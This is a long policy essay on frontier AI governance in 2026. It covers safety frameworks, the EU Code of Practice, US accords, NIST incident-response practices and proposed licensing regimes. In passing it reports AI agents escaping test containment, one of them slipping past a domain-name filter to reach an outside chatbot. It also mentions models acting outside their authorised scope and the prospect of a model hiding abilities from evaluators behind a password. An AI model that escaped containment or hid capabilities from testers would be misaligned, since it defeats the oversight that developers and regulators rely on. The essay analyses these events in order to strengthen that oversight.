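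At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to do much of this, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and define the threshold at which a risk would become intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risk below that threshold, it would not develop or release the model. But the companies set their own thresholds, and the commitments include no penalty for exceeding them.

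The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers less discretion. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must describe measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and estimate when a model will reach the next. It may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must first reduce them, and if necessary restrict or recall the model.

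The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer looks for qualified ones and can't find any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### The American documents of autumn 2026

The White House accord of 29 September, titled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is one page long and contains no capability thresholds. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers that a company should have: internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor who checks them independently, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test, or what the committee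 must do after a bad result. Companies don't have to publish the audits.

On 3 December the administration and the signatories agreed on dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Companies should form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. This is tolerable if the auditor helps to improve the standards, but it makes an early clean report worth little.

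The federal guidance of 16 October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), goes into much more detail. The standards institute NIST, which houses CAISSI, wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. It sets out ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision.

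The first two practices cover preparation, and several of their points match failures from that summer. Developers should confine agents' communication to intended channels, which OpenAI's agents escaped before the attack on Hugging Face. They should tell agents exactly what is out of bounds, which AISI had failed to do in July. They should also limit network access to approved addresses where possible and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

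The Vanguard USA summarises the later stages. Developers can detect an escape by planting canaries, markers that reveal when an agent has reached something it shouldn't. They should have a policy for shutting agents down even if only the monitoring has failed, and they should preserve weights and test environments for investigators. They should check that every containment measure works before restarting. Senior leaders should let a run start or resume only if they find the risk acceptable. The last three practices cover telling affected parties, the government and the public.

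The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The definition doesn't require injury or financial loss, so the breach of the Australian Medicare portal would almost certainly qualify, although it probably falls outside California's legal definition. The agencies also want to hear about near misses, which count separately.

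Actions that an attacker induces, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page, don't count as uninstructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target, though one event can be both.

The agencies left a severity scale for incidents to future work, so for now each developer decides what is "significant". NIST also plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

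| Document | What a developer should do if the risk is too high | Who judges the risk | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emerging Processes* (UK, 2023) | Be ready to pause | The developer | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Not develop or release the model | The developer | None |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (2025) | Reduce the risk before proceeding, and restrict or recall the model if necessary | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office can challenge it | Fines if the conduct breaches the AI Act |
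| White House accord (2026) | Fix the problems found | Internal team, auditor and board committee | None in the text |
| Ten US practices (2026) | Not start or resume until leaders are satisfied | The developer's senior leaders | None |

### Broad aims or exact rules

These documents mix broad aims, such as keeping risk acceptable, with instructions specific enough for an engineer to follow immediately. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines when a regulator should use principles and when it should use rules, covering the same nine practices as the British document. A principle might require that frontier systems be "safe and secure", while a rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities with a specific protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to companies what is required, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.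 Principles adapt better, but they give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce.

They recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. Over time, regulation should probably become more rule-based, though a few requirements could be rules from the start.

The advice depends on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and changing, and many safety practices are new. Developers are best placed to invent better ones, but their incentives differ from the public's. Regulators lack expertise and information, and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Finally, frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if these assumptions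 are wrong.

In late 2026 the assumptions hold much better for some practices than for others. No one has a proven protocol for deciding whether a model would misuse its freedom, so guidance on that question should still be a principle. Containing a test is closer to ordinary computer security. A regulator could already require that an agent being tested for hacking can reach only listed internet addresses, and that someone try to break out of the test environment before the test begins. If OpenAI and AISI had followed such a rule in July, it might well have prevented both escapes.

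Even here, a rule can fail if it is too exact. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a domain-name filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A company could have complied with a rule requiring that filter, and the agent could still have escaped. It is safer to require the result, that no unapproved traffic leaves the test, and let testers try to get some out.

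The White House accord follows only part of this advice. It contains the principle that controls should be "robust", but no public authority supervises how companies interpret it, so each company decides what its own promise means. In the approach Schuett and colleagues recommend, close oversight compensates for the vagueness of principles and for developers' incentives.

### Five ways in which guidance gains force

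The simplest way to make guidance binding is to require a company to publish its own policy and follow it. California already does this, and New York will from January. Legislators then don't have to write a technical standard, and a company can't easily complain that its own rules are unworkable.

But a company that faces penalties for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. In California it may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy. Calvin says the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. California's law requires a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic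 risk from internal use, but the description need not include a promise to stop that use.

Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties under the AI Act. A signatory can't amend the code alone, so the code is harder to weaken than a company's own policy. Its main weakness is that each signatory defines its own levels of acceptable risk, so how much the code constrains signatories depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a bad definition.

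Under a licensing law, an authority could make compliance with a scaling policy or a code a condition of the licence.

A government can also make guidance binding by putting it into its contracts. The Pentagon's contracts require many defence suppliers to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a guide to protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. Suppliers that falsely claim to comply can face fraud suits. The ten practices could become contract terms in the same way. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would make the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report security incidents within 72 hours. Procurement is quick and needs little new law, but it doesn't reach a developer that sells nothing to the government. A government may also waive its terms if it badly wants a model.

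Lastly, a regulator can punish a company for breaking a public promise. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, and a commentary from the Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might use that power against a signatory that ignores the accord. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. That is easier if a company promised an audit and hired no auditor than if it promised "robust" controls and arguably fell short. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company violates it.

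The Cato commentary welcomes the accord's flexibility but points out that new developers haven't signed it and that nobody knows which sanctions the government might use. Courts could eventually treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, making it harder for a developer without an auditor to defend itself after an accident. That would take years of litigation, and Congress could act faster. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*.

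### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

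Version 3.0 puts more weight on disclosure. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from a roadmap of the company's own goals and regular risk reports. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this work in October 2026, almost three months early. Others can hold Anthropic to a dated goal, but this one includes no promise to delay a model if the company misses it.

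Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes beyond a table of thresholds. It argues claim by claim that catastrophic harm from the company's models is unlikely, and lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's change log explains that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. This gives the reviews some independence from management, although the trust is still part of the company's governance.

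GovAI gives the change qualified support because it considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't keep. A developer that pauses alone may also fall behind a less careful one without making anybody safer. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points have merit. A pledge that a company drops once it becomes hard to keep gave people less assurance than they thought, which is a reason to doubt other companies' pledges too.

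The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks it can't keep below its threshold. No one can enforce that commitment. California's law, already in force in February, would at most have required Anthropic to publish a justification. The EU code still obliges Anthropic to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, so a version of the old pledge still has some legal weight in Europe.

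An outside authority could have dealt with the competition problem by requiring every developer in its jurisdiction to pause at the same threshold, so that none would lose ground to the others by obeying. Foreign developers could still catch up, but the authority could at least judge how large the lead was, rather than leave the estimate to a company with a stake in the answer. It could also have set the thresholds itself. Before the August report, Anthropic changed two of its own, on automated AI research and on novel biological and chemical weapons. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but under a public standard someone else would have had to agree to them. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. His own company's experience is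 good evidence that they should be required to.

### OpenAI and the Astra models

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a scaling policy can interrupt a model's development. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI also suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The company designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

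OpenAI gave a small group of testers the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), while the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. This is staged release much as the guidance describes it. OpenAI also gave up time and probably revenue to follow its policy, which is evidence that such policies are not only for show.

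This process was weak because OpenAI set the standard, judged the model and approved its own protections, all within a few weeks. The April 2025 version of its framework called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate protections. Axios reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI was planning to rewrite its safety rules. The new protections may have been excellent, but outsiders could not check them against a standard that predated the decision and that OpenAI could not change.

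An authority could have set that standard earlier and checked the classification. The outside evidence was mixed, as Astra failed Irregular's hardest challenges but later beat AISI's Zero Energy range. An authority would also have had to weigh the supply-chain attacks in AISI's pre-release test. The public learned about those attacks only on 28 September, 25 days after the release began.

OpenAI then shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A policy based only on capability thresholds would have missed the reported problem, which was with the model's behaviour.

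OpenAI's decision applied only to its own model. An authority that received the same test results could have asked whether other companies' models had the same fault and, if it had the power, held those back too. It could also have examined what happened inside the company. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a pause in most training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The ten federal practices, published three weeks later, call for the developer itself to verify containment before restarting its agents. An authority could have sent its own testers to try to break out of the containment before the restart.

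## How a licence could work

A law that lets an authority block models has to specify which act needs permission. The act could be training a model, giving outsiders access to it, or running an AI company, and licensing each one prevents a different failure.

### The failure each licence prevents

The main purpose of a development licence, which covers training, is to prevent theft. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier models in the United States, points out that a model's weights amount to a single computer file. A thief who copies the file gains about as much as if he had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A release licence comes too late to prevent this, but a development licence can require a secure data centre before there are any weights to steal. It can also set conditions for dangerous tests on unreleased models, though officials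 have to write those conditions before the model exists.

A release licence prevents a developer from giving outsiders a model that has done badly in tests or that nobody has tested properly. But a company that keeps its best model for its own staff doesn't need a release licence, unless the law treats internal use as release.

The company itself holds a developer licence, which guards against bad management. OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach, for example, came from the company's procedures and had little to do with which model was involved. A developer licence could require prompt warnings to victims, whatever the model. But revoking the licence would shut down every product the company sells, including those that hospitals and businesses rely on. Officials would hesitate to do that over a late warning, and the company would know it, so a developer licence needs smaller penalties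 too.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development*, by the RAND analyst Smith (2024), adds a licence for hardware. Microsoft, for example, would need a licence for a data centre in which others train frontier models. OpenAI would then apply to train a model there, and apply again to release it. Smith also describes a simpler option, a single licence at release, which a developer could obtain only if it had trained the model safely and securely. This would give a company that wants to sell its model a reason to be careful, but it would give no such reason to a developer that never plans to release one. Refusing the licence also would not recover stolen weights.

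### One model through the approval process

Salvador's scheme combines a development licence with a release licence. He bases it mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft, and imagines a similar agency for AI. Suppose a developer wants to train a model that needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The developer first reports how much computing it plans to use. It could normally go ahead without a licence if the total were below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though the agency could still examine a model just under the threshold or one with an unusual design. This model is over the threshold, so the developer has to apply for permission to train it.

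The application describes the model, its training data and its planned release. It includes a training schedule, predictions of what the model will be able to do at several checkpoints, the safety measures, and the security of every site that will hold the weights. A board of government officials and independent experts checks all this and can inspect the sites.

The predictions determine how much protection the board requires. Suppose the developer predicts that the model will solve 30% of a set of hacking tasks, give or take 5 percentage points, when training is 40% complete. If it solves 33%, training continues as planned. If it solves 45%, the developer has to revise its later predictions, and the board can demand better security or, in an extreme case, pause the training. Salvador's example of an extreme case is a model that matches the best in the world after only a third of its training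 and is still improving fast. A developer has to pay for protections it doesn't need if it overestimates the model's abilities, and risks a pause if it underestimates them.

This is a good way to make a developer commit to predictions before it knows the results. But the checkpoints only detect surprises, and a model can develop exactly as predicted and still be dangerous. The scheme also allows wide margins for very new kinds of model, which are the most likely to surprise people.

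While the model trains, the agency writes a list of requirements for release and the developer plans tests to show that the model meets them. Aviation requirements can be very exact. For example, emergency lights must keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Salvador wants each AI requirement to have a reliable test, and the whole list to be enough to decide on release. He thinks writing this list may be the scheme's hardest problem, because it won't include dangers that nobody foresaw.

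A long list can also cause trouble when every test on it is good. Suppose there are 100 tests, and each wrongly fails a safe model 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a safe model fails at least one is:

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%

The agency will therefore have to allow some retests, but each one gives a dangerous model another chance to pass. If a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, and the developer may repeat it until the model passes, the model has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. A sensible rule would require the developer to explain each failure before a retest, and the agency to consider all the results together.

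After training, the developer runs the tests and explains why the results satisfy each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the developer which ones. Salvador warns that a developer could cheat as Volkswagen did when it installed software in 11 million cars that reduced their emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. The developer could submit a model that hides an ability unless the user enters a password, or submit one model and release another. Salvador doesn't think anyone has a reliable answer to such a substitution, or to a company that secretly uses an unapproved model internally. He recommends protecting and rewarding employees who report such violations, because an employee exposed Volkswagen's.

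If the model doesn't meet a requirement, the board can ask for more evidence or conclude that the model can't pass as it stands. The developer can then retrain it and repeat much of the testing, or apply for a narrower release. A model whose filters don't stop criminals from getting hacking advice might still qualify for use by a few verified security companies.

The certificate lists the permitted uses and makes all others unlawful. Salvador counts internal use as deployment, so the developer needs approval before its own engineers use the model. The certificate can also require outside monitoring, an emergency shutdown procedure, and security at every site that runs the model.

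The certificate doesn't expire, but the agency and the developer retest the model periodically, using the latest methods for bringing out its abilities. The developer reports incidents and near misses, and inspectors check that it is meeting the conditions. The developer must tell the agency before retraining the model to fix a safety problem, but the model normally stays available while the agency repeats some of the tests. If inspectors find a violation, the agency can fine the developer, suspend the certificate or revoke it.

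### Deadlines, silence and appeals

Salvador sets no deadline for the agency at any stage and provides no appeal. Approval has to be explicit, so an agency that doesn't reply has in effect refused. After release, however, the model stays in use if the agency does nothing.

| Stage | Who has to show what | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The developer reports its planned computing | A model below the threshold goes ahead; one above it waits |
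| Approval to train | The developer justifies its predictions, safety measures and security | Training can't start |
| Training | The developer reports the results at each checkpoint | Training continues |
| Requirements | The agency specifies what the model must achieve; the developer proposes tests | The developer can't complete its case for release |
| Evidence and decision | The developer shows that the model meets every requirement | The model stays unreleased |
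| Conditions | The agency writes the terms of use | There is no certificate, so release stays unlawful |
| Monitoring | The developer reports incidents and changes | The model stays in use |
| Withdrawal | The agency finds a violation | The model stays in use |

American drug law used to treat the regulator's silence as approval. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the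 FDA's active approval.

A company may start testing a new drug on people if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. This is a reasonable division, because a trial exposes fewer people and doctors watch them closely. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund reviews, and in return the FDA has accepted targets for finishing them. It now aims to decide on most new drugs within 6 or 10 months. If it misses a target, it has to account for the delay, but the drug stays off the market. The median review took 32.5 months in 1980 and 11 months in 2022, according to figures Salvador cites.

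A frontier model may be out of date after eleven months, so an AI agency would have to decide within weeks. It could do so only if it had followed the model's development since before training, as Salvador proposes.

OpenAI's proposal favours the developer. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), published in June, calls on Congress to strengthen CAISSI, the federal testing centre. Khan (2026) examines the proposal clause by clause in a critique titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under OpenAI's plan, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release once the centre had enough expertise. The centre could recommend changes but not block the release. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release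 the model without penalty.

Suppose the centre has one month for each evaluation and can work on two models at a time, so it can evaluate 24 models a year. If five developers each submit eight models or major updates in a year, at least 16 of the 40 will go unexamined. If all five submit a model in the same month, three will go unexamined even in an otherwise quiet year. Khan objects that the requirement would therefore be weakest when the centre was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

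An extension is the better choice for the most capable models, provided that it's short and the agency has to explain why it needs one. An agency with no time limit could block a model by ignoring the application. If models were released automatically when time ran out, a government could weaken oversight by cutting the centre's budget, without changing the law.

Companies also need a way to challenge a refusal. American law usually lets them ask a federal court to review an agency's final decision, or to order the agency to act after an unreasonable delay. Judges mainly check whether the agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons, and they are unlikely to evaluate the model themselves. A case can easily outlast the model's time at the frontier. A quick appeal to experts who took no part in the original decision would be more useful to a developer, with the courts available afterwards.

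The law should also specify what happens to the model during an appeal. If the agency refused a release licence, the model stays unreleased. If it suspended a model already in use, a judge might restore access until the case ends, which could take months. Developers would therefore have a much stronger incentive to appeal a suspension, even with a weak argument.

### What other industries can lend

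An AI agency could license a model in stages, first for a few hundred trusted users, then for a larger group and finally for everyone. Drug companies collect evidence in a similar way, testing a new drug on a small group and using the results to design later trials with thousands of patients. But the comparison fails because the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, so a trial can measure whether the drug treats them and what harm it does. People may use the same AI model to write a school essay, run a company's accounts and search for flaws in a power station's software, and they will find uses that no trial included. The first few hundred users may also behave much better than the public.

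An AI agency can borrow the design certificate from aviation. Once the FAA has approved a type of aircraft, the manufacturer can build many copies without having the design approved again, but it needs approval for significant changes. The FAA can also ground a type after an accident, as it did with the Boeing 737-9 MAX in early 2024. Aircraft designs change slowly enough for this to work, but an AI model can change within weeks of approval. Developers will put off safety repairs and other changes if each one needs a new certificate, yet without any recertification the certificate will soon no longer match the model in use. Salvador suggests a compromise in which developers give notice of changes and repeat some tests. This is sensible for repairs, but new abilities should need approval before users get them.

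Nuclear regulation separates permission to build from permission to operate. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs a construction permit and later an operating licence. A newer procedure combines the two, but sets out in advance the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before starting up. Salvador's scheme is much the same, since the developer gets permission to train a model before the tests that determine whether the model can be released. The American government also keeps inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, and this could work for the few companies that train frontier models.

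Shutting down a reactor, though, removes most of the danger of an accident, whereas revoking a model's licence affects only the copies that the authorities can find. The agency should therefore demand more evidence before licensing the publication of a model's weights than before licensing an online service, which it can suspend the next day.

Banking is the model for a developer licence. American banks need a charter, and examiners regularly look at their management and internal controls as well as their accounts. If a bank gets into trouble, regulators can restrict its growth or remove its managers before they consider closing it. If they do close it, they usually arrange for another bank to take over the deposits, so that customers keep access to their money. An AI law could similarly require developers to plan how to move essential customers to another company's model, which would make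 the threat to revoke a licence more believable.

The comparison with banks has limits too. Bank regulators can estimate possible losses in money and require a bank to hold enough capital to absorb them, but no amount of capital would make up for a deadly epidemic. And when regulators take over a failed bank, they control its accounts, whereas a regulator that took over a failed AI company might find that others already had copies of its models.

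### When approval regulation works

Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined whether the agency's approach would suit frontier models. Their 2024 paper "An FDA for AI?", which Salvador draws on heavily, defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with government permission that depends on the results.

The main benefit of a licence is that it makes companies test more, because the regulator demands more evidence than they would. If a company is satisfied with a failure rate below 1 in 100 and the regulator insists on 1 in 1,000, the company needs about ten times as many clean test runs. Approval can also help buyers, who can't run such tests themselves and would otherwise have to trust the seller.

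Companies have more reason to be honest with a regulator if they'll need its approval again. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies make more profit from new products than from old ones, so they regularly need new approvals. Salvador argues that this incentive should be strong in AI, where a model loses its lead within about a year. Boeing needs approval for a new type of aircraft much less often, and he suggests this may help explain why it was willing to mislead the FAA about the 737 MAX. Boeing settled that case in 2021 for more than $2.5 billion.

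The argument is persuasive for a company that expects to keep selling models for many years, but weaker for one that believes its next model will put it permanently ahead, because that company would care less about future approvals. Salvador acknowledges that secret internal use becomes more tempting as very valuable AI seems closer. That is a reason to inspect companies most closely when they report the fastest progress.

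Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful about the evidence. Approval regulation works best with large samples and well-defined risks, and frontier AI has neither. A drug trial can compare the number of heart attacks among thousands of patients who took the drug and thousands who didn't, but no one can run a similar trial on the risk that a model helps to start an epidemic.

The FAA can set a numerical risk limit for commercial space launches because it has better data than AI regulators do. Its rules limit the expected number of casualties from a launch to 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 launches. An AI agency that adopted such a limit would have no reliable way to calculate whether a model met it. It could instead require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and refuse to license any model whose risk was plainly unacceptable. This is workable, but it leaves more to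 officials' judgement and gives companies more to dispute on appeal.

Regulators also tend to assume that the worst accident so far is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and Ezell call this the Lucretius problem, and it would be easy to make that mistake now. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved agents breaking into computer systems, so a list of requirements based on them might cover containment thoroughly but include little about biological risks.

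Some parts of a licence are more open to doubt than others. Testers can count how often a model acts outside its authorised scope, and an inspector can check whether a data centre is secure. There is much more evidence of this kind than there was in 2024. An agency could license models on these grounds while treating its estimates of catastrophic risk as uncertain.

The number of applicants also has to stay manageable. Salvador expected few applicants because training frontier models is so expensive. But he also cites a forecast that the cost of training a model as capable as one at the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If anything like that happens, the agency will have to process far more applications or exempt models as capable as those it was created to examine. Salvador suggests several tiers, from simple reporting to the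 full process.

### The legal authority to issue licences

Smith considers which part of the federal government could run a licensing system and finds no perfect candidate. The Commerce Department had experience with export controls on AI chips and administered the reports that developers had to file under the Defense Production Act. In January 2024 it was also setting up the testing institute that later became CAISI. The Energy Department has national laboratories and some of the world's most powerful computers. It also has legal control over nuclear weapons secrets, which is relevant when testers check whether a model reveals them. Congress could also create a new agency. Smith thinks its speed and technical expertise would matter more than its place in the government, since most specialists work in industry or universities.

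None of this gives the government legal authority to require a licence. The Defense Production Act let the Biden administration demand information, a much smaller power than stopping a company from training or releasing a model. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which makes it riskier to base a new licensing system on an old statute. A dependable licence therefore needs an act of Congress that specifies which activities require permission, who grants it, what the applicant must show and how long the decision may take.

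Congress would also have to decide how easily the agency can change its standards. Khan notes that an agency normally has to publish a proposed change to binding rules, invite comments and explain its decision. This makes it harder for companies to rewrite the rules in private, but it is slow. Congress could require this process for the general requirements and let the agency add conditions for a particular model, provided it gives reasons that a court can review.

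### The proposals compared

The proposals differ most over who can stop a release and how much they have to prove. Where the table lists ordinary court review, the general law on agency decisions would apply unless Congress limited it.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests | Who can block | On what standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Energy Department programme | Release is unlawful without taking part | Participation in the programme | Ordinary court review |
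| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | The most capable models | CAISSI | No one | None; the developer publishes the findings and its response | Nothing to appeal |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Very large models from the biggest developers | Testing system modelled on aviation | The government, before or after release | Failure in the tests | Ordinary court review |
| Anthropic's draft bill (reported November 2026) | The biggest developers | The developer and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of a listed catastrophe | Higher court |
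| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Advanced models, before internal use and release | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger | Ordinary court review |
| Jayapal's charter outline (October 2026) | AI companies of any size | Charter review, repeated every ten years | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more; a new authority for the rest | Terms of the charter | Ordinary court review of the authority; very little against Congress |

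Like a release licence, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a condition for release, but a developer meets it by taking part in the tests, even if the results are bad. The senators' 2023 framework went further. It proposed licences that depended on risk management, testing before release and incident reporting, with a regulator that could audit applicants. The later bill would give the government much better information than it has now, but the government would need another law to act on a bad result.

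OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that the company supported risk assessments before release as part of licensing requirements. Its 2026 blueprint would require the assessments but let the developer decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. Publicity may be enough to discourage releases that customers would object to. The blueprint also says developers should remain liable for severe harms. Khan replies that neither publicity nor liability can undo a catastrophe, so the proposal is weakest against the dangers it is mainly meant to address.

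She also warns that if Congress overrode state laws before the centre had working tests, developers would for a time face neither the state rules nor a working federal replacement. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks once the federal system is in place. Congress could avoid a gap by keeping the state laws in force until the centre has completed a specified number of evaluations.

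Anthropic's two proposals place the burden of proof differently. Under the June framework, as Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Under the later draft bill, according to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

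Under a licensing system, an agency could reasonably treat GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation as a failed test and withhold permission until OpenAI fixed the problem. Under the draft bill, the government would instead have to show that such an attack could soon cause a catastrophe. It might succeed, since the 2017 NotPetya attack, which spread through a compromised update to accounting software, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. But OpenAI could answer that the simulation left out the filters its customers would face, and the model could stay available while the judge considered the case.

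Under the draft bill, the government would get evidence quickly, because outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of a listed catastrophe to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A judge would also protect developers from an official who acted for political reasons. These are advantages, but they suit a power to suspend better than a licence, because the model would be lawful until the government won in court. Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, the developer would instead have to wait for approval.

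Jayapal's outline would have Congress approve charters, a task it usually leaves to agencies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law, which the president can sign or veto. Approving a charter would therefore probably need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. In 1832 Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States, and the bank lost its national role when its old charter expired four years later. If OpenAI or Anthropic lost its charter this way, it would have to stop operating, however safe its models were, unless the law let it continue while it reapplied.

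## Control over release without a licensing law

In June 2026, without any licensing law, officials in Washington took one company's models off the market and delayed another's launch. Whether this amounts to licensing depends mainly on whether the government would punish a developer for refusing to comply. If it would, developers need its consent to release a model, even if the arrangement is called voluntary. Otherwise, officials can influence a release but can't veto it.

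A statutory licence takes away a developer's freedom to refuse, but it normally comes with published criteria and a right to appeal to a court. Without those, the developer depends on the goodwill of the officials in charge.

Officials can penalize a company without fining it, and they rarely put threats in writing. American judges have faced this problem in cases where officials pressured companies to suppress someone else's speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable person would see an official's conduct, in context, as a threat. The same question is also useful when officials ask a developer to hold back a model.

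### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May 2026. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted a limit of 14. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days and is otherwise much the same.

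Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up the review. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes these steps:

1. The agencies create a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which also hacks foreign networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.
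2. A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
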